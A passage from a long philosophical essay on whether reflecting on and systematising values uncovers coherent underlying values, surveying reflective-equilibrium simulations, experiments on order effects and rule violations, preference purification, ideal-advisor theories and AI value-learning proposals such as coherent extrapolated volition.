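Unlike the people in this model, real people rarely start with every relevant case in front of them. They meet cases one at a time, and may revise a principle before they hear the next thought experiment. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten people who reason this way.

In the model, a case is a list of features that are either present or absent. A rule consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the typical one and still fall under the rule. The person has intuitions that she should accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, she can change the typical case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition, or put the case aside for later. She never reverses an earlier verdict, and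 she always eventually reaches an equilibrium.

Suppose two people are working out which promises are binding. They consider whether a promise was made to an adult, freely, seriously and in writing. Both start with the rule that the typical binding promise is made to an adult, freely and seriously but not in writing, and that other promises count if they differ from it in at most one feature. Then they hear about a promise made to a child, freely, seriously and in writing. Both feel that it is binding, even though it differs from the typical case in two features.

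One person changes the typical case to a promise made to a child, and the other changes it to a promise made in writing. Either change makes the rule cover the new case without reversing a past verdict on the original typical case. But the two rules now disagree on six of the sixteen possible promises, even though both people began with the same rule, met the same case and had the same intuition about it. For example, a serious written promise that an adult received under pressure is binding under the second rule but not under the first.

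Disagreements like this accumulated in the simulations. When the ten people started with different rules, they usually ended with close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped, but the more intuitions people had, the further they drifted apart, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. The groups came close to agreement only when their members shared a great deal, including the starting rule, the order of the cases, a ranking of features by importance, and habits for dealing with conflicts. Making the intuitions cluster around a shared necessary condition also helped, but only when there were few intuitions.

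These results are more pessimistic than Freivogel's, partly because of the rule against reversing earlier verdicts, which guarantees that each person will reach an equilibrium but makes early choices permanent. Neither model lets people argue with each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that much of the agreement in real communities comes from contact between people, for example when a court follows an earlier court's decision or a teacher tells students how most philosophers judge a case.

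### Too conservative or too radical?

In the worked examples, the process overturns convictions that many people would want to keep, but the standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that it changes too little. Peter Singer raised a version of this objection in 1974, and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised another in 2010. The critics say that people who start with prejudices can make them consistent and connect them with a principle, and still end up with prejudices.

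Freivogel tested this objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles that covers the starting convictions and then adds whatever follows from them. The other drops a conviction at random if the set is inconsistent and otherwise changes nothing. He ran 11,250 simulations, using two sets of weights.

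The result depended on the weights. With one set, the model moved people less far from their starting convictions than the first conservative procedure, and it removed inconsistencies less well than the second. With the other set, it did better than both. The settings that did well gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that the method isn't too conservative if it gives these theoretical virtues substantial weight.

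This reply works for people whose prejudices are unsystematic. But suppose someone believes that only members of his own nation matter morally, and that all his other convictions follow from this. His theory has one principle, it matches his convictions exactly, and he has changed nothing. He scores 1 on all three measures, so no choice of weights gives him a reason to revise his views.

Something from outside the model would have to change his convictions. Rawls's restriction to considered judgements might exclude those that come from fear or self-interest. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that the method doesn't need a stronger filter at the start. They would rather examine doubtful convictions during the process than ignore them from the beginning, and they think critics overlook how much the method depends on a person's other beliefs and on other people.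 A nationalist who has to explain why birth on one side of a border matters so much will need beliefs about history and human nature, and some of these may be false. Beisbart and colleagues can include such background beliefs by adding logical relations to the list, but someone still has to decide which relations to add.

This model therefore gives no general answer to whether the method is too conservative, or to most other questions about its performance. Freivogel and Cacean tested the original version and three variants on lists of 12 to 18 sentences, with many different weights and starting points. The results depended crucially on these details, and no version was best in every respect. Full equilibria were rather rare. They also point out a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives every theory with a single principle a score of 1. "Always save the most lives" and "the bystander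 must not push the man" count as equally systematic if each is a theory's only principle, although the first settles far more cases.

Real moral questions also involve many more sentences than the simulated ones. Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's argument uses 25, so a person who revised her convictions as the original model requires would have to compare about 850 billion possible sets at every step. We therefore can't learn much about actual people from the exact percentages in these simulations. The worked examples are more useful, because anyone can check the arithmetic and see that a demand for fewer principles is enough to overturn a consistent conviction.

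### Why anyone would do it

A person can also systematise her values without working through a list of convictions. Richard Ngo, a researcher mainly interested in how the goals of AI systems might change, described one way this happens in *Value systematization* (2023). The person comes to see her existing values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value.

Suppose a man cares separately about honesty, generosity and keeping promises, and then comes to think of all three as ways of making people happier. At first he behaves as before, because all three usually do make people happier. But he once promised a dying friend, with nobody else present, that he would visit her grave every year. The journey is long, and nobody will be happier if he makes it. He no longer has a reason to go, because he now values keeping promises only as a means to happiness and not for its own sake.

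In the formal model, the person notices a conflict between a principle and a conviction and gives up one of them, but the man in this example needn't notice anything. He can sincerely say that he still values keeping promises, and his friends may see no difference for years.

The computer engineer Wei Dai responded to Ngo by asking why anyone would do this. When two values conflict, a person could follow whichever feeling is stronger. The man could visit the grave in years when his feeling about the promise is stronger than his reluctance to travel, and stay at home in other years, without deciding whether promises matter for their own sake.

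A wish to be consistent doesn't fully answer Dai's question. Most participants in the war dilemma gave answers that fitted a stable ranking without being asked to derive them from a principle. A better answer is that feelings can change with the wording of a question or the order of the cases, while applying a rule produces the same verdict each time. Rules also let other people predict what someone will do and object if he makes an exception for himself.

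But a long list of specific rules would provide these benefits too. The man could adopt the rule that promises to the dying are binding and leave his other values as they were. So these benefits don't explain why he would want a few broad principles instead of many narrow ones. The model of Beisbart and colleagues can't explain this either, because the modeller sets the strength of that wish as an input.

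## What happens to people's values when they reflect on them?

Psychologists and economists have studied how people revise their values, usually in sessions of about an hour. They have asked people to give reasons for their values, to judge the same cases in different orders, and to reconsider choices that broke a rule they had accepted. Many people changed their answers. The changes sometimes made their judgements more consistent, but often depended on which cases or arguments they had just seen.

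### Giving reasons for a value

People often use their values to justify their opinions but seldom have to justify the values themselves. Maio (2002), in *Values*, gives the example of abortion, which one person opposes because life is sacred and another supports because it promotes freedom.

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested what happens when people have to give reasons for their values. They suspected that values are truisms, meaning beliefs that most people share and rarely question. Someone who has never heard honesty questioned may have no arguments for it. In the first of three experiments, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how important they rated those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not given them supporting arguments. In the third, the effect appeared in people with a range of characteristics.

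Reflection can therefore change how much weight people give a value even when nobody has pointed out a conflict. In the second experiment, a few ready-made arguments made a difference, which they should not have done if people were discovering how much they already cared about honesty. It seems more likely that people were working out an answer from whatever reasons they could think of.

### The order of the cases

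People's judgments about cases also depend on what they have just thought about. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the switch case and another runaway-boxcar case, in which saving the five meant either pushing a hiker onto the track or dropping someone through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

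People who judged the switch first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. People who had just judged one of the other cases gave it 4.2, on the bad side. Ratings of pushing and dropping moved less. The order therefore affected how many people saw the two acts as morally equal:

| | Rated both acts the same, switch first | Rated both acts the same, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and push | 24% | 45% |
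| Switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case as the others. Thinking longer changed their answers, since 39 per cent of them rated the two acts the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much as it affected the others' answers.

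Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts the same when the switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance. Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' verdicts, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

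The same participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the options described how many people would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when they described how many would be saved. Everyone then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers shifted towards those people usually give to the wording they had seen first. This counts against Mandel's suggestion that readers take the numbers as minimums, because that reading should have had the same effect whether a wording came first or second.

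#### From verdicts to principles

Order matters more if it also affects the principles people go on to use, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. They asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than throwing the switch. Among philosophers who had judged the switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had judged the push first. Apparently some people judged the cases, noticed whether their verdicts differed, and chose a principle to match.

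The larger experiment in 2015 didn't reproduce this result. In that experiment, 59 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch first supported the doctrine, as did 62 per cent of those who saw it second. The two experiments weren't identical, and too few philosophers in the second one had taken part under the original conditions for a direct comparison. But the choice of cases did affect philosophers' views on a different principle. Of those who had seen the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen the push.

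There is strong evidence that the order in which people consider cases affects their verdicts, but mixed evidence that it affects their principles. If it does affect their principles, the effect of a chance ordering could last well beyond the first few cases, as it does in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations.

### Judgements that shift to fit each other

People also make their judgements fit together without trying to. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people to rate features of a job, such as the salary and the commute, and then to choose between two job offers. Before people had committed to either offer, their ratings began to rise for the features of the one they favoured and fall for the features of the other. In 2008 the same researchers and a colleague reported that these shifts faded after the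 decision.

Holyoak and Derek Powell argued in *Deontological Coherence* (2016), a review, that moral judgement works in a similar way. On their account, a person's verdict, principles and beliefs about the facts influence each other until they fit. Someone coming to think that a war is justified may also come to believe that it will be short and that stopping aggression matters more than they used to think. If so, people's values can look consistent while they are making a decision because they have adjusted them to support it, and the next decision may call for a different adjustment.

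Other changes last longer. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Powell and John Hummel reported that people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle became less confident in it after considering one dilemma, in which nearly everyone judged the act with the best consequences to be wrong. Their confidence in the principle was still lower several hours later. Freivogel's imaginary person resolved the conflict in the opposite way, by keeping the principle and reversing her verdict on the switch.

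### When people see that they have broken a rule

In those experiments, people may not have noticed that they were making their judgements more consistent. To test more directly whether people want to be consistent, economists have shown them that their choices break a rule.

The most famous person to face this test was the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented him with two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke a principle of his own theory. In a common version of the problem, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize:

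| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people pick the safe option first and the risky option second. But in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore those tickets, and without them the two choices are identical. Savage changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected a mistake. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since a person might give special weight to the certainty of a million dollars. The original answers don't form a cycle or contradict each other, so someone can reject the sure-thing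 principle and still have consistent preferences.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a problem of this kind, showed them arguments against their answers, and let them choose again. The most common response was still to break the principle.

The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result with real payments (described in Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*). At first 60 of their 147 participants broke the principle, and after reading the arguments 61 did. The total barely changed because similar numbers switched each way. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying the principle, while 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's. Some of them may have been wavering anyway, but Allais's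 argument probably persuaded some people, because the violations mostly followed the pattern he defended after participants read the arguments, but not before.

#### Choosing between the rule and the choice

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. The rules included transitivity and the requirement that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. About 85 per cent accepted each rule.

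The participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules with them. For example, someone might prefer a 40 per cent chance of $6 to a 20 per cent chance of $10, but choose the $10 gamble when a 20 per cent chance of $7 was also available. The $7 gamble is plainly worse than the $10 one, which makes the $10 one look attractive. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

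Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. To check that people weren't just agreeing with any rule they saw, the researchers had also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". About 11 per cent of participants accepted these.

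| Rule broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 violations) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity (41) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite rules (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, they kept the rule about four times in five. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, so no more than about half of the violations led people to correct their choices. The result for transitivity is the most relevant to consistency and among the clearest. Participants who had accepted transitivity and then made circular choices usually changed those choices to fit the rule, and hardly ever gave up the rule.

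### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments disagree partly because the researchers asked different people to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit independence, the third rule in the table, in 34 per cent of violations. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, which seems to support Allais, 53 per cent of those who broke the closely related sure-thing principle switched to obeying it. Violators were thus at least as willing to accept the rule there as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. But Humphrey and Kruse also gave people who had obeyed the principle an argument for breaking it, and many then broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave nobody such an argument, and asked people to reconsider only when they had broken a rule they accepted.

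Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment to address this. Their 237 participants could revise all their choices, including those that had followed the rules. The researchers also left out the opposite rules, since an absurd rule may make an ordinary one look more attractive. And they chose gambles that gave people an understandable reason to break a rule. In this one, the top row gives the chance of each pair of outcomes:

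| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. One of the rules therefore favours the first gamble. Yet someone who picks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning nothing and finding out that the other gamble would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might prefer to avoid that.

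Each participant could break four rules. In about a quarter of cases, a participant broke a rule and then clearly either corrected the mistake or stood by the choice. In about 30 per cent of these cases, the participant came to accept the rule and followed it, while in the other 70 per cent they rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Deliberate violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity.

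These percentages aren't directly comparable with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because Herweg and colleagues counted people who had never accepted the rule. Someone who misunderstood a rule could also reject it and keep breaking it. The way Herweg and colleagues displayed the gambles probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants who saw the gambles as lists instead of tables behaved much the same.

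Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about adding a third option. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for the third-option rule and transitivity. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

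Some people may also change their choices just to follow a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their experiment online with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of violations, and those who had accepted its opposite changed theirs to fit that rule equally often. The researchers think online participants paid less attention. In the same experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule of independence. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often. These results don't suggest that more reflective people are more attached to the rule.

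All these rules concern gambles for small sums of money, and people may feel differently about a moral judgement that changes with the wording of the question. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in giving different answers to differently worded versions of a problem. Arguments for and against doing so barely changed their minds. McKenzie and colleagues largely agree with the participants. If someone's values don't rank two options, choosing one under the first wording and the other under the second isn't an error, because neither choice is worse by their own standards. This defends a person who can't rank the two disease programmes, but it is a weaker defence of the philosophers who said they had a settled view on such problems and still changed their answers with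 the wording.

### An hour and a lifetime

Most of these experiments measured changes within a single session, but there is some evidence that reflection can have effects outside the laboratory. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of the first group's purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the second group's stayed at 52. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching caused the change. As in the sure-thing experiments, people's conclusions depended partly on what they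 were given to think about.

Over a lifetime, accidents like these might cancel out, because a person meets similar cases many times, in different orders and different words, and hears arguments from several sides. The philosophers are the nearest thing to a test of this. Most had doctorates and their median age was about 45, yet the order of the cases still affected their answers. But a quick rating on a scale from 1 to 7 isn't the same as a position worked out over years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson to treat the switch and the push as equivalent in one order and different in the other.

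Thomson did change her mind about the switch, but it took her 23 years. An hour-long experiment is too short to produce or detect a change like that. And no one can rerun those years with different cases, colleagues and objections to see whether she would have reached the same verdict.

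## Is there a coherent set of values beneath the inconsistent ones?

When Thomson changed her mind about the switch, she may have worked out what her values had implied all along, or she may have given up one value for another. The same is true of anyone who makes their values consistent. If a coherent set of values already lies beneath their conflicting judgements, they are discovering it; otherwise, they are adding something to their values that wasn't there before.

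### True preferences and mistaken choices

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. This is difficult if those preferences change with something like the layout of a shop. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't made them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein compare people's actual decisions with those they would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification.

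Purification works well for some choices. Energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. Even critics of purification accept that these customers really prefer to pay less (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*). Circular choices may be similar, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually corrected theirs if they had already accepted transitivity.

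Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a mathematical form of purification in 2001. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about medical risks. The answers don't fit expected utility theory, which values a risky option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The doctor fits the answers to a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and give losses more weight than equal gains. She then removes both distortions from the model and treats what remains as the patient's real preferences.

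It isn't always clear what to remove to make values consistent. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the sellers' median value was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Both figures fit a true value of $3.12 if people weigh losses about 2.3 times as heavily as gains. They fit a true value of $7.12 equally well if people undervalue things they don't yet own by the same factor. We can't tell from the prices alone which group made the mistake.

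### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They test this picture with Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria. A customer called Joe chooses whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control.

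SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not settle which is better unless there is a correct formula for combining health and enjoyment. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning he would break by choosing it. If they are right, correcting all of Joe's mistakes might not make him consistent. If rationality required ranking every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, and there would be little reason to say that Joe had it all along.

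Savage's answer to the Allais problem shows how a person can resolve an inconsistency without discovering a hidden preference. After his two choices broke his own principle, he asked himself whether he would exchange a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the guaranteed money, so he changed his second choice to match. As Infante and colleagues point out, this third preference added to the conflict, and he let it decide because he felt surest of it. Someone who felt surest of the original second choice could have changed the first one instead.

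Hausman replied that economists can identify some true preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems clear that he really prefers fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe may regret the cake when he sees his waistline in a mirror, but might equally have regretted the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking Joe which self is the true one doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is. Their argument is a good one for a man who values both health and small pleasures, but it is less convincing for a smoker who wants to quit even while lighting a cigarette.

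Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification differently. He defines a person's purified preferences as those they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. This definition doesn't assume a rational agent inside anyone, but several coherent sets of attitudes may be equally close to the person's actual ones. For example, the flat-hunter who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal puts a different flat at the top.

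Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but denies that this makes their true preferences precise. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat and looks at a long row of flats, each with slightly less tacky fixtures than the one before. No single change, such as replacing one golden door handle, seems to make a tacky flat tasteful. To rank the flats transitively, this person must still prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, but the desire for good taste doesn't determine where. Thoma concludes that what is best for such a person may be indeterminate until they choose where, and perhaps even afterwards. The argument doesn't establish how many choices are like this, which is an empirical question.

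There may still be a partial ranking to discover. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists should exclude choices people made while confused or misinformed, then rely only on preferences that stay the same in every setting. Under this approach, Joe might prefer fresh cake to stale cake but have no ranking of cake against fruit.

### The advice of a better-informed self

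Philosophers have developed a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton argues that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation.

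The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own good without appealing to anyone else's standards. It also treats the informed self as an advisor rather than a model to imitate, since the informed Lonnie knows that the actual Lonnie is thirsty even if he isn't thirsty himself.

Choosing between whole lives is harder than choosing between drinks. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one advisor could know what every possible life would be like. Not knowing other ways of living is part of the experience of growing up in an isolated religious community, so an advisor who has already experienced city life can't have the same experience. The advisor could live each life without remembering the others and recover all the memories at the end, but someone who remembers hundreds of lives may react to each of them very differently from someone who has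 lived only one. Sobel also worries that a perfect advisor might see ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their character, and an advisor who could appreciate every life would need a very unusual character. The actual person might reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different from her should count as her own.

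A defender could reply that the advisor only needs to compare the lives a person could realistically lead. If no point of view allows a fair comparison between two of them, the theory can leave them unranked. With this reply, the defender can keep the advice to Lonnie but has to accept that full information might not produce a complete ranking.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why anyone who holds this kind of theory should consult an idealised self. People trust a thermometer more when it is in good condition because they think there is a temperature for it to measure. But defenders of ideal advisors usually deny that there are independent facts about what is good for a person. They think the advisor's wishes make something good. Enoch argues that they therefore can't give the natural reason for preferring informed wishes, that they are more accurate than uninformed ones.

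One answer is that information helps a person's desire reach its real object. Lonnie wants milk because he thinks it will comfort him, but it won't. Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that the central idea of these theories itself requires some idealisation, though not the kind most of their defenders have in mind. The first answer justifies correcting false beliefs, but making desires coherent needs a separate defence, because Lonnie could know everything about milk and still have desires that no small set of principles explains.

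### Whether everyone's advisors would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that if there are moral facts, fully rational people would all want the same things for their own sake, because argument would gradually remove poorly supported desires. If people would converge in this way, systematising their values would uncover a single set that everyone has reason to accept.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his earlier defence of this claim a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names suggest the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and reaches a coherent position. Smith can't say which of them has reasoned badly without first knowing what is really desirable, and agreement between such reasoners was supposed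 to establish that.

Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. Just as a good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host, a good agent is one that reliably does what it has most reason to do. Someone whose desires change over time may fail at this, for example by spending money at 30 that he will need for a different project at 60. Other people may also get in his way. Smith thinks an agent would be most reliable in a world where everyone had two strong desires: to help all agents keep their abilities to learn and act, and not to interfere with how they use them. He therefore proposes that lacking these desires is itself a rational failing.

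This argument might give everyone a reason to adopt the same values, but it doesn't show that they already hold them. Smith accepts that a selfish man can have coherent desires without having either of Smith's two. The argument also assumes that the selfish man should care about being a good agent. Enoch questioned this kind of assumption in 2006, asking why someone shouldn't be content to be a "shmagent", who acts much like an agent but doesn't aim to meet the standards of agency.

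### Several sets of preferences behind the same acts

Even if a person has true preferences, their behaviour may not reveal them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person as a combination of preferences and a planner, the process that turns preferences into acts. An observer sees only the acts, and for any set of preferences, some planner would turn them into exactly those acts.

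Joe's purchases illustrate the problem. Each row of this table gives a different account of him, with made-up numbers for how much he values each item:

| Value of fruit | Value of cake | Value of position | Joe's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | None | Adds 2 to whatever is at the front |
| 2 | 3 | None | Adds 2 to whatever is at the front |
| 2 | 2 | 2 for being at the front | None |
| 2 | 2 | 2 for being at the back | Always picks the option he values less |

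On the first account, when the cake is at the front, Joe sees it as worth 4 and the fruit as worth 3, so he takes the cake. When the fruit is at the front, he sees it as worth 5 and the cake as worth 2, so he takes the fruit. The other accounts predict the same two choices, but they differ on what the cafeteria should do. On the first, it should put the fruit at the front, and on the second, the cake. On the third, Joe does equally well either way. On the fourth, the staff should hand him whatever is at the back.

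The last account sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. A short addition, such as "he wants to do exactly this and never makes mistakes" or "he wants nothing and simply follows the rule", turns any rule that predicts all of Joe's acts into an account of his preferences. These accounts are therefore almost as simple as any that fit his behaviour. A realistic account will probably be more complex, because it needs more information to separate his wishes from his weaknesses.

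Joe could also tell the staff what he wants, but speech is behaviour too, so someone still has to assume that his regrets reveal a mistake rather than a passing mood. Hausman suggested testing people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that preference reversals make this hard, because neither choosing between options nor pricing them is obviously biased. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that finding true preferences takes assumptions about what counts as a mistake, not that no such preferences exist. People make these assumptions about each other every day, but behaviour alone can't confirm them.

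### Extrapolating what people would want

Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in how an AI could learn what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed an ambitious goal for such a system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Helping Fred means giving him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extend this reasoning to all of humanity by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

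Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong. The extrapolated wishes could contradict each other, which he called muddle. They could be unpredictable, which he called spread, and the multiple equilibria in Freivogel's simulations suggest that this is a danger. They could also be far from a person's present wishes, which he called distance, making them hard to explain to her or, at the extreme, incomprehensible.

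*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises three problems for the view that people should value whatever their idealised selves would value, which Carlsmith had been inclined to believe. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values (indeterminacy). She could use her own values to choose between them, but on this view those values get their authority from the idealisation (circularity). And if she treats her values as something for a future or imaginary self to reveal, she may avoid decisions that are hers to make (passivity). Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, but thinks they also have to create themselves, often in the present.

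A value could also exist in an undeveloped form, as an acorn contains the beginnings of an oak. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, suggests that a value has merely unfolded if it couldn't have developed in any other relevant way. Suppose Clara once thought that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could have refined the same value differently, for example by deciding that white lies are acceptable or that honesty matters only when people are honest willingly. By Ammann's test, then, her value has changed rather than merely unfolded. A defender of hidden values couldn't identify one version as Clara's true value by saying that she was always disposed to develop it in the right circumstances, because the same would be true of the other versions.

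Other writers question whether preferences are the right thing to look for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of both. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

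Trying to find out what a person values may also change those values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that choosing between two options can make people like the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference at first. An AI that keeps offering someone choices could therefore find increasingly coherent preferences that it had helped to produce. Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how AI systems influence people's values over time, instead of treating those values as a fixed target.

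According to Heylighen, natural selection gave animals values that stand in for fitness, meaning survival, growth and reproduction. A dislike of bitter berries, for example, helps an animal avoid poison. But even if every human value originated this way, fitness wouldn't be what people value underneath. A couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake about their love for each other. Replacing their values with the pursuit of fitness would produce a coherent system, but one they had never accepted.

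### Agreement in ordinary cases and disagreement in extreme ones

Two systems of values can agree on every case a person has met, so that both look like the values beneath her judgements, and still disagree on new cases. *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, explains how. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip usually isn't the one with the strongest arms. Similarly, countries where people rate their lives highly tend to do well on other measures of happiness, but Scandinavian countries do best in surveys of life satisfaction and Latin American countries in surveys of positive emotions.

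Alexander thinks moral theories behave in the same way. Suppose a woman values both pleasure and friendship, and each of two theories keeps only one of them. These scores, which are also made up, show how much of each value five options would provide:

| | Pleasure | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
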